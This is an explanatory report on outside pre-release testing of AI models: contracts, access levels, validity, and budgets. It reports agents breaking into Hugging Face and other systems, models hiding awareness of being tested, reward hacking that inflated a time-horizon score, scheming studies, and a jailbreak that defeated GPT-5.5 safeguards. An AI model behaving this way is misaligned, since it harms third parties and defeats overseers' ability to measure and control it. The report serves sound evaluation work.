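# Independent evaluation of AI models before release: checking validity, controlling for test awareness, and keeping records a regulator can verify

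## What outside evaluators do before a model is released, and what a score leaves out

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a new AI model before its developer releases it. Evaluators give the model questions to answer or a simulated computer network to work in, and study what it does. Some test how far the model could help a person hack a company or build a biological weapon. Others look for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying to the user or acting outside the assigned task. Developers run these tests themselves and also let in third-party evaluators, which are separate organisations that the developer does not own. OpenAI says it has used outside testers since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory experiments and offensive hacking.

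Most readers see the result of an evaluation as a headline score, a single figure such as the share of tasks solved. Developers publish these scores in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, often with little explanation of how the testers arrived at them.

### From the test to the release decision

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers the British body's first year of work, describes four evaluation techniques. Automated question sets are the cheapest, because another language model grades the answers against an expert's marking scheme. In agent tasks, the model uses software tools over many steps, often to find a "flag", a piece of text the testers hid on a target computer. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Human uplift studies compare people who use the model with people who have only existing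 tools, such as internet search.

The institute first ran a light round of automated tests, which took a few days. If a result was worrying or surprising, it followed up with manual work, up to a full red-team exercise lasting several weeks. It warned against basing strong claims on automated tests alone.

The developer decides what happens next. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before that decision. If a model proves strong at hacking or biology, the developer may make the public version decline certain requests. If it lies or does things outside its task, the developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that British and American government testers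 found safety problems that developers then addressed before release.

Outside evaluations do not license a model for release. The AI Security Institute thought the science was too new for an outside test to certify a system as safe. In the longer term, it aimed to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a capability threshold, a level of skill at which the developer or a government should act.

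### Who the evaluators are

The British and American governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute has been building its team since November 2023 and covers chemical, biological and cyber misuse, autonomy, effects on society and the strength of safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October 2026.

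The American centre is weaker than the British one. It receives 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and has no permanent director, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, published by the Associated Press (AP) in November 2026. Two former officials told the AP that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Congress had been asking since August why the centre had stopped publishing its AI safety reports.

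Outside government, a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, according to an estimate Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom gave NPR. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. According to its *Scheming research*, it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. SecureBio tests what models know and can do in biology. Transluce is another nonprofit in the field. Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, entered the field as a partner of Anthropic in September 2026.

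### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

In the summer of 2026, autonomous agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts a wave of similar admissions that followed, including the hacking of an Australian government website. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The companies responded to the incidents by promising access to outside evaluators. In late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that includes work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research,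 METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which analyses models during training, as "embedded" assessors who would work inside the company. Safety researchers immediately objected that OpenAI's terms fell well short of what its chief executive had promised, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

These arrangements respond to a gap in pre-deployment testing. Outsiders have often tested only the final checkpoint, the saved version of the model that the developer is about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking an embedded role when it wrote this, so it had a stake in the conclusion. But the point about timing holds, because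 testing the finished model cannot prevent harm that an earlier version has already done.

Some evaluators have therefore begun to examine companies as well as models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR planned to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of release dates.

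### Evaluation, verification and audit

People often use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" interchangeably, so a developer that has bought one can seem to have bought another. Brundage and colleagues distinguish them. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Verification is narrower. It confirms whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a company's claim about how much computing power it used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

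They define a frontier AI audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep access to non-public information. They use "assessment" to mean anything that involves evaluation, verification or both.

A team that gives a model 100 hacking tasks and counts the successes has carried out an evaluation. Checking the developer's statement that the released model is the same version the testers saw is verification. The team has carried out an audit only if it has examined the company's records and practices against a standard. METR (2026) is an example of work on a claim. It reviews Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development, and no task score could settle whether that reasoning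 holds. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

### What exactly gets tested

A model needs surrounding software, called a harness, to click, type commands or remember yesterday's work. The harness includes the prompts, tools, memory, retries and control code through which the model works on a task, and its design can decide the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of a session as it grows. The budget of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) matters as much. In one of the UK institute's hacking exercises, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the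 top of that range, so a score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do through the choice of prompt, harness, tools and budget. Evaluators may also give the model extra training or try to get round its safeguards. Too little elicitation makes a capable model look weak. But if the team tunes its prompts on the same tasks it later scores, the score comes out too high, so the AI Security Institute used separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

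The evidence for all this is in the transcript, the full record of one run, including its inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where available, the model's written reasoning. A score of "solved" or "failed" reduces a transcript of perhaps hundreds of steps to one bit.

How hard evaluators should push a model depends on what the test is for. Strong elicitation is right for a capability test, which measures the best the model can do. A test of a behavioural tendency measures what the model does when it could do otherwise, and a strong push changes that behaviour. Apollo found in December 2024 that several leading models could scheme when it strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. That is evidence of an ability, but it doesn't show how often the models would scheme without the nudge. OpenAI's playbook is not meant to settle how outsiders should evaluate such tendencies.

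A safeguard test checks whether the protections around a model hold against an attacker. When the UK institute's experts tested GPT-5.5, they found a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden hacking content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They also built a custom harness to reuse the pattern from one request to the next, as a determined attacker might. If they had tried only simple prompts, their result would have supported a claim only about unskilled attackers.

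### Whether the score supports the claim

Four properties decide how much a reader can take from a score.

- Construct validity is whether a test measures the capability or behaviour that its users claim it measures. A multiple-choice quiz on virology, for instance, is weak evidence that a model can guide a beginner through laboratory work.
- Internal validity is whether the result comes from the model's behaviour and not from a fault in the test. When a server crashes halfway through a task, the "failure" in the results belongs to the server.
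- External validity is whether the result holds outside the test, in real use. A model that takes over an undefended practice network may get nowhere against a company whose staff watch for intruders.
- Reproducibility is whether another team, with the same model version, tasks, code and settings, would obtain the same result within the range that chance allows. If nobody wrote down the token budget, a second team can't even attempt it.

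Validity depends on the claim as much as on the test. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) shows this with GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. The paper assesses three claims based on the same high score. The claim that a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry is, for the most part, well supported. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences in general needs more evidence, since GPQA covers three sciences in one format. The claim that it has general graduate-level reasoning is largely unsupported, because nothing in the benchmark links success on these questions to reasoning in other fields.

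### One score, two conclusions

Two honest readings of the same test result can differ widely, as a hypothetical case shows. A model attempts 100 hacking tasks, once each, and the scoring program counts 57 as solved. The developer has said that it will add safeguards before release if the model can solve at least half of the tasks. The headline score of 57% is above that threshold, so by that score the developer must add the safeguards.

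Then someone reads the transcripts. In 20 of the 57 successes, the model found the answer in a file that the testers had accidentally left in the environment, and did no hacking. In 30 of the 43 failures, it declined to start the task.

| What happened (invented figures) | Tasks | Scored as |
|---|---:|---|
| Solved by the intended route | 37 | Solved |
| Answer found in a leftover file | 20 | Solved |
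| Tried and failed | 13 | Failed |
| Refused to start | 30 | Failed |

Two analysts start from the same score of 57%, and each corrects only one of its two faults. The first stops counting successes that relied on shortcuts, reports 37%, and concludes that the model is below the threshold. The second excludes refusals, because a refusal is not evidence of inability, and reports 57 successes in 70 attempts, or 81%.

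For a claim about capability, the transcripts are conclusive for only 50 of the 100 tasks, the 37 that the model solved properly and the 13 that it tried and failed. It might have been able to solve any of the other 50, so the share it could have solved under these conditions is between 37% and 87%. The developer's 50% threshold falls within that range, and only another run, with the file removed and the refusals dealt with, can narrow it. For a claim about safeguards, the 30 refusals count as successes, at least against a user who asks once and gives up.

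Corrections of this size occur in practice. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it first estimated a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning shortcuts the evaluators had not intended. OpenAI reports that counting only the successes without reward hacking lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

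## Agreeing the terms: independence, access, time and the right to publish

In the invented case of the 100 hacking tasks, reading the transcripts turned a score of 57% into a range from 37% to 87%. An outside evaluator could have made and published that correction only if the developer let it see the transcripts, gave it time to read them and could not block publication. The two sides settle these terms in a contract before the first run. Where no law compels access, the developer can refuse any term, and an evaluator that signs a weak contract can't make up for it later with better statistics.

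### Ownership, other business and payment

The closest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of its conditions: evaluators must have enough technical access to assess the particular characteristics they are testing.

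The AI Evaluator Forum returned to the subject in September 2026 with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), six days after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The letter has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR and Transluce. They give AEF-1 as an example of the terms they want in enforceable rules.

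Under the letter's conditions, an AI company must not own or govern the organisation that evaluates it. The evaluator must have no other significant commercial business with the company and accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings. It must also keep full editorial control and disclose any conflicts of interest. A breach makes a favourable finding weaker evidence, though it doesn't make the finding false. For example, an evaluator whose parent company earns money from a partnership with the AI company has something to lose by finding a serious problem.

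The rule on payment forbids a bonus for a clean result but allows an ordinary fee, so an evaluator hoping for a second contract still has a reason to be lenient in the first. According to a summary by the marketing site Stan Ventures, OpenAI in 2025 paid assessors or subsidised their computing costs without tying the money to the results. That would satisfy the rule but leave the incentive to win repeat business. The letter's signatories address this elsewhere by asking for funding that continues even when the evaluator's conclusions are unflattering.

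Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Accenture, conflicts with the condition on other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and that the two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership dating from December 2025. Accenture would not qualify as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes Anthropic's programme, because evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it.

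An evaluator that meets every condition on ownership and money can still depend on the developer, which may decline to invite it back. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledges that it needs good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise, including the option for participants to leave silently. METR also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and in some cases refrained from making an unflattering claim.

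### What each level of access can show

Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose defining it with three access levels, each combining access to the model with technical information about it.

With black-box access, evaluators send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes along with its reasoning traces, the steps it writes out before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as activations, which are the numbers the model computes on the way to an output, or log-probabilities, which show how likely it was to choose each token. White-box access lets evaluators inspect the whole model and train it further.

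| Level | What the evaluator gets | A conclusion it permits | A conclusion it does not permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | The model can do this dangerous task, because it did so in the test | The model cannot do the task, because a better method might have drawn the ability out |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | The model is likely to give a dangerous answer at about this rate, even if few samples contain one | An attacker who retrained the model would get no further |
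| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | Further training of this kind does, or does not, bring out the ability | The company's staff and monitoring would catch misuse after release |

The conclusions in the table follow from what each level lets an evaluator do. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AL1 might suit a minor update to an existing model, AL2 a significant jump in capability, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the evaluation.

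A developer can provide reasoning traces and versions without safeguards through an ordinary interface, without giving evaluators access to the model's internals. Both help evaluators interpret results. If a version that never refuses also fails a task, refusal can't explain the failure, and the traces may reveal whether the model tried. OpenAI gave METR (2026) this kind of access to GPT-5.6 Sol, providing the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, raw reasoning, a guide to setting up its harness and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. The list doesn't include activations or a way to train the model further, so METR could not have tested what a determined user might achieve by retraining it.

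Technical information helps an evaluator even when its access to the model stays the same. The evaluator can't tell whether the version it tested resembles the one customers will use unless it knows how the developer will configure the product. Seeing the developer's own results also lets it look for what the developer missed.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, argues that evaluators need much more than access to the interface. Apollo is concerned that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. Reasoning traces show this only when the model writes the thought down. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, it also examined the model's internals. It found unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, against 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words, so an outside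 evaluator with only the traces would have missed most of it.

Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have at least the model's raw reasoning and activations, versions with reduced safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. It also proposes a parity rule, under which outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Apollo would benefit from these terms, but its best evidence comes from a developer's tests of its own model, and the parity rule covers only access that a developer has already built for itself.

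Developers reply that every new form of access creates another way for secrets to leak or tests to go wrong. Charnock and colleagues partly agree, noting that evaluators can work out a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities. A malicious evaluator could also use a version without refusals to help with a cyberattack, and an honest one working for several companies might inadvertently carry know-how between them. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners in which models had gone beyond a test's intended boundaries. Those incidents are a good reason for stronger containment but a weaker one for keeping the work in-house, since OpenAI's own testing had led to the Hugging Face break-in only weeks before.

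Other industries limit the danger with measures such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an auditor opens, and rooms where visitors read documents on site. Charnock and colleagues think these measures can probably contain the security risk, and that standard terms and a dedicated liaison would reduce the burden on the developer's staff. They are more cautious about some newer privacy-preserving software, which must become more efficient before companies can rely on it at scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also favours rigorous and secure outside assessment, but only "where appropriate", and developers currently decide when it is appropriate.

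### How long the evaluators get

Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute may follow up a worrying result with weeks of manual work, which is impossible in that time. A clean result from such a short test means that a quick search found nothing. The longest assessments on Charnock and colleagues' scale take more than 20 working days, which is enough time for evaluators to build tests for the particular model, debug them and run them again.

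Some recent engagements are longer. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December 2026, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will have four months at OpenAI.

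More access can make a short test harder to finish, because there is more to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave them two days on site at first, and six in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators themselves said have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong and overconfident.

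Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make the results useful now that companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. The Hugging Face investigation suggests part of an answer. Access lets an evaluator collect evidence, such as thousands of transcripts, but somebody competent then has to read it and connect it to a claim before it can support a conclusion about risk.

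### Who can change the report

Developers usually see a report before the public does. In a confidentiality review, they look for material such as trade secrets or customers' data and ask the evaluator to remove it. In an accuracy review, they point out factual mistakes. Neither review has to weaken the findings. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, explicitly as a notice, not a request for approval. It then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information the companies had supplied.

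A developer with the right to approve an evaluator's report can block its publication. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this in a note on independence, so readers know about the approval requirement, but they can't tell whether the review changed what METR wrote.

The developer's power to remove material then matters a great deal. The open letter's signatories would allow a time-limited redaction process to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's agreement with METR is similar. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic may ask METR to remove only narrowly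 defined kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

OpenAI kept more control in its agreement with Transluce. It can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public report will therefore cover only released models, although internal models can do harm before release, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Transluce still keeps editorial control, may disclose that the restrictions affected its conclusions, and will give the full report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

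Apollo's agreement has an unusual clause, quoted by thezvi, that bars Apollo from publishing information based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the logs don't show this and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

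Redactions are easiest to judge when the evaluator marks them, but even a careful evaluator may not mark them all. METR acknowledged that the companies had removed details supporting its key claims from the *Frontier Risk Report*, and that some of these removals were not marked in the text. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tries to indicate where a conclusion relies on non-public evidence, but says it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of its own report. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received non-public evidence through internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Readers cannot check this evidence and have to trust METR's account of it.

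Keeping some evaluation material secret protects the public. Publishing a set of questions about biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon, and the questions would no longer be a fair test, because future models might train on the answers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much transparency as possible by default. According to UK AISI's summary, the paper recommends withholding items such as hazardous datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. The evaluator can still publish its method and the limits of its result.

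### What became of the September pledges

Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to the employee-like access that both companies promised. The six METR researchers working with Anthropic have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, and it encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Only METR has these terms so far. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators with very different rights. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

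METR also did more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in October and November. The November review covered the use of AI to speed up model development. NPR reports that this review raised concern in the field about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

OpenAI's four pilots, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. METR will study misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest yet of its kind, and OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which led thezvi to compare the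 arrangement to contract work.

The terms on conversations with staff are the most contested. Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

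A dispute over dismissals has made this harder. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, frightened employees will tell an evaluator less. The open letter asks for evaluators to be protected against retaliation, but doesn't ask for the same protection for the staff who talk to them.

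Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if OpenAI has the final say over much of what it covers. Thezvi welcomes the pilots as useful work by credible groups that OpenAI admitted voluntarily, but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That gap limits the pilots more than their length does.

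### Who should pay

Critics of the present system doubt that an evaluator can be independent while it needs the developer's permission to work and, in some cases, the developer's money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Some evaluators take no payment from the developer, including Transluce in its pilot with OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce still needs money to pay its staff, and an article in Tech Policy Press describes philanthropy as too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

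The article proposes that AI companies pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. Evaluators would no longer rely on a fee from the company they were testing, so they would be less likely to lose income over an unflattering report. However, the industry would still supply the money, at first through its own association. If payment were voluntary, companies that disliked the results could stop contributing. The fund also would not secure access, because even a well-funded evaluator would have to wait for the developer to let it in.

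Public evaluators get their money from taxpayers, so they don't need a developer's next contract. But they depend on the government of the day, as the American centre's small budget shows, and President Trump has signalled to AI companies that he intends to let them police themselves. Public money doesn't guarantee much time with a model either. The British institute is better funded, but it was one of the two evaluators that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

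## Writing the claim and the test plan before the first run

An evaluator usually starts with a question such as "Is this model dangerous?", which no experiment can answer directly. The same model may be a serious threat to a hospital's network but useless to someone trying to make a toxin, or it may be dangerous only when used by someone with a large computing budget. The evaluator has to narrow the question until a particular result would answer it.

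### From a question to a claim

According to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), its French counterpart advises evaluators with limited resources to start by settling what decision the result will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. If the developer would release the model whatever the score, the evaluator's time is better spent on another test.

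The team next defines the capability it will measure. "Hacking" can mean anything from guessing a password to running a months-long intrusion, so two teams can both measure it and get unrelated results. In July 2026, government institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It recommends defining the capability precisely, listing what the definition leaves out, and measuring the capability's parts separately. For example, a team might define hacking as breaking into a small company's network from outside, without human help, and leave out staying hidden afterwards.

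The tasks only stand in for that capability, so the claim depends on how well they represent it. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and defend such assumptions. It names three: that the threat model (the account of who might do what harm, and how) is comprehensive, that the tasks are valid proxies for the real activity, and that the testers drew out enough of the model's ability. It found that many such assumptions could not yet be well justified. Stating them still helps, because a security specialist can then object, for example, that none of the practice networks has anyone defending it.

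The claim ends with a threshold and the decision that follows from a score on either side of it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. Without that registration, a developer that promised extra safeguards if its model scored 50% or higher can respond to a score of 54% by arguing that the tasks were unrealistic. The argument may be right, but the developer could have raised it before the test, when it already had the tasks.

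The size of the test also limits the claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how many harmless responses in a row are needed to support a claim of safety. To shift the odds tenfold in favour of a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% rate, an evaluator needs 458. If both rates are ten times lower, the same formula gives about 4,600. Kaur works at a security company's research lab, but anyone can check the arithmetic, which assumes that the trials are roughly independent. A team with 500 prompts can therefore work out before testing that its results will provide little evidence about very rare harms.

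### Choosing the harness to fit the claim

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 sorts the claims that evaluators make into three kinds, each of which needs a different harness.

| Kind of claim | Harness it needs | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have | With good tools, the model can take over a small company's network |
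| Controlled comparison | The same tasks, scoring and budget for every model, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand | The new model solves more of these tasks than the old one |
| Safeguard performance | A setup designed to produce the strongest credible attack by the adversary in question | An expert with two weeks cannot get the public version to write working attack code |

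Problems start when an evaluator runs a test suited to one kind of claim and reports another. Using the same harness for every model allows a fair comparison, but that harness may lack a feature that one model needs for long tasks, so that model's score is weak evidence of the best it can do. Giving each model its own optimised harness reveals more of its ability. But if one model then scores higher, the difference may come from the harness, and OpenAI wants such results labelled as comparisons between whole systems.

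OpenAI cites METR's time horizon as an example of a fixed setup used well. METR applies the same tasks, scoring method and small set of harnesses to every model in a batch. When it enlarged the task set and changed the software that runs the tests, it reported the changes and retested models under the new setup.

OpenAI asks evaluators testing its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent. This steers outsiders towards an OpenAI product, but it also makes them less likely to underestimate what customers will be able to do, as they might if they tested the model only through a bare interface.

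How much effort to put into elicitation depends on whose abilities the test represents. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, expertise and computing power, so a harness that takes a specialist team a month to build poorly represents what a casual, unskilled user could do. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

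### Setting the budget

OpenAI cites a gain of up to 59% from the UK institute's hacking exercise, and that gain had not levelled off at 100 million tokens. A model that runs out of tokens fails the task, even if it was one step from finishing. A larger budget would turn some of those failures into successes, but how many is unknown without a longer run, so a score that is still rising is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

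A fixed token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the compute a model needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, at least in hacking and software engineering. A model needs millions of tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. When AISI raised the budget on a set of shorter hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the leading models' estimated time horizon, at 80% reliability, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

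More tokens help on some benchmarks but not all. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on several public benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average, though on only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that all four agent systems it tested kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but with shrinking gains.

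*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents given longer runs sometimes lose answers they got right in shorter ones. This differs from McFadyen and colleagues' results partly because of scoring. They credit a run from the moment the model first submits a correct answer, so their curves cannot fall as runs get longer. That method suits hacking, because an attacker who gets into a network knows it, but it suits medical advice less well, because a patient who receives three different answers can't tell which was correct.

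The plan should specify how many answers the model may submit and whether it is told if each one is correct. McFadyen and colleagues found that allowing repeated submissions raised scores by 6 to 17 points on all five benchmarks where they tested it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct and 9 when it was not.

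A team also needs a way to decide whether the score has levelled off. UK AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget, which makes the last doubling a natural place to look. McFadyen and colleagues use this measure:

growth = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.301, the result is the number of percentage points the score would gain from a tenfold increase in budget if it kept rising at the same rate. They treat less than 1 point as weak growth. This is a demanding standard for a small test. In a test with 600 attempts, two successes that arrive only in the second half of the budget raise the score by 0.33 points, or 1.1 points per tenfold increase, which is enough for the score to count as still rising.

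Nobody can raise the budget forever, so the limit has to be based on the attacker's resources. OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attempt costs 100 dollars and works 2% of the time, a success costs 5,000 dollars on average. A criminal gang may find that cheap, even though a 2% success rate looks reassuring.

### Keeping tuning and scoring apart

A team that wants the best from a model has to try out prompts, tools and settings, and it needs tasks to try them on. The International Network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

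- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 tasks, for trying things by hand and reading what the model does
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the team doesn't look at while tuning and uses only for the final score

The percentages are a rule of thumb, because what matters is having enough tasks in absolute terms. A team with thousands of tasks does not need to use three-quarters of them for tuning.

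The Network calls mixing tuning and scoring data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts once each on the same 30 tasks, and the model would solve half of such tasks in the long run with any of the prompts. If chance affects each prompt's score independently, the best of the 20 will score about 67% on average. The same prompt would score about 50% on fresh tasks, so a team that reports 67% overstates the model's success rate by 17 points without cheating or miscalculating.

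Tuning the test setup on the same tasks used for the final score can inflate that score. An inflated score can cause a false alarm by putting a model over a safety threshold it hasn't really reached. In a comparison, the model that received the most tuning looks stronger than it is. Near-copies of a task can also inflate the score if some are used for tuning and others for scoring, so they need to go in the same set when the team divides the tasks.

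### Preregistering the plan

Separate sets don't stop a team from choosing its analysis after seeing the scores. It might drop refusals only when that helps, and either choice can sound reasonable. Preregistration prevents this by having the team write down what it will test and how it will analyse the results, in a document dated before it has any data.

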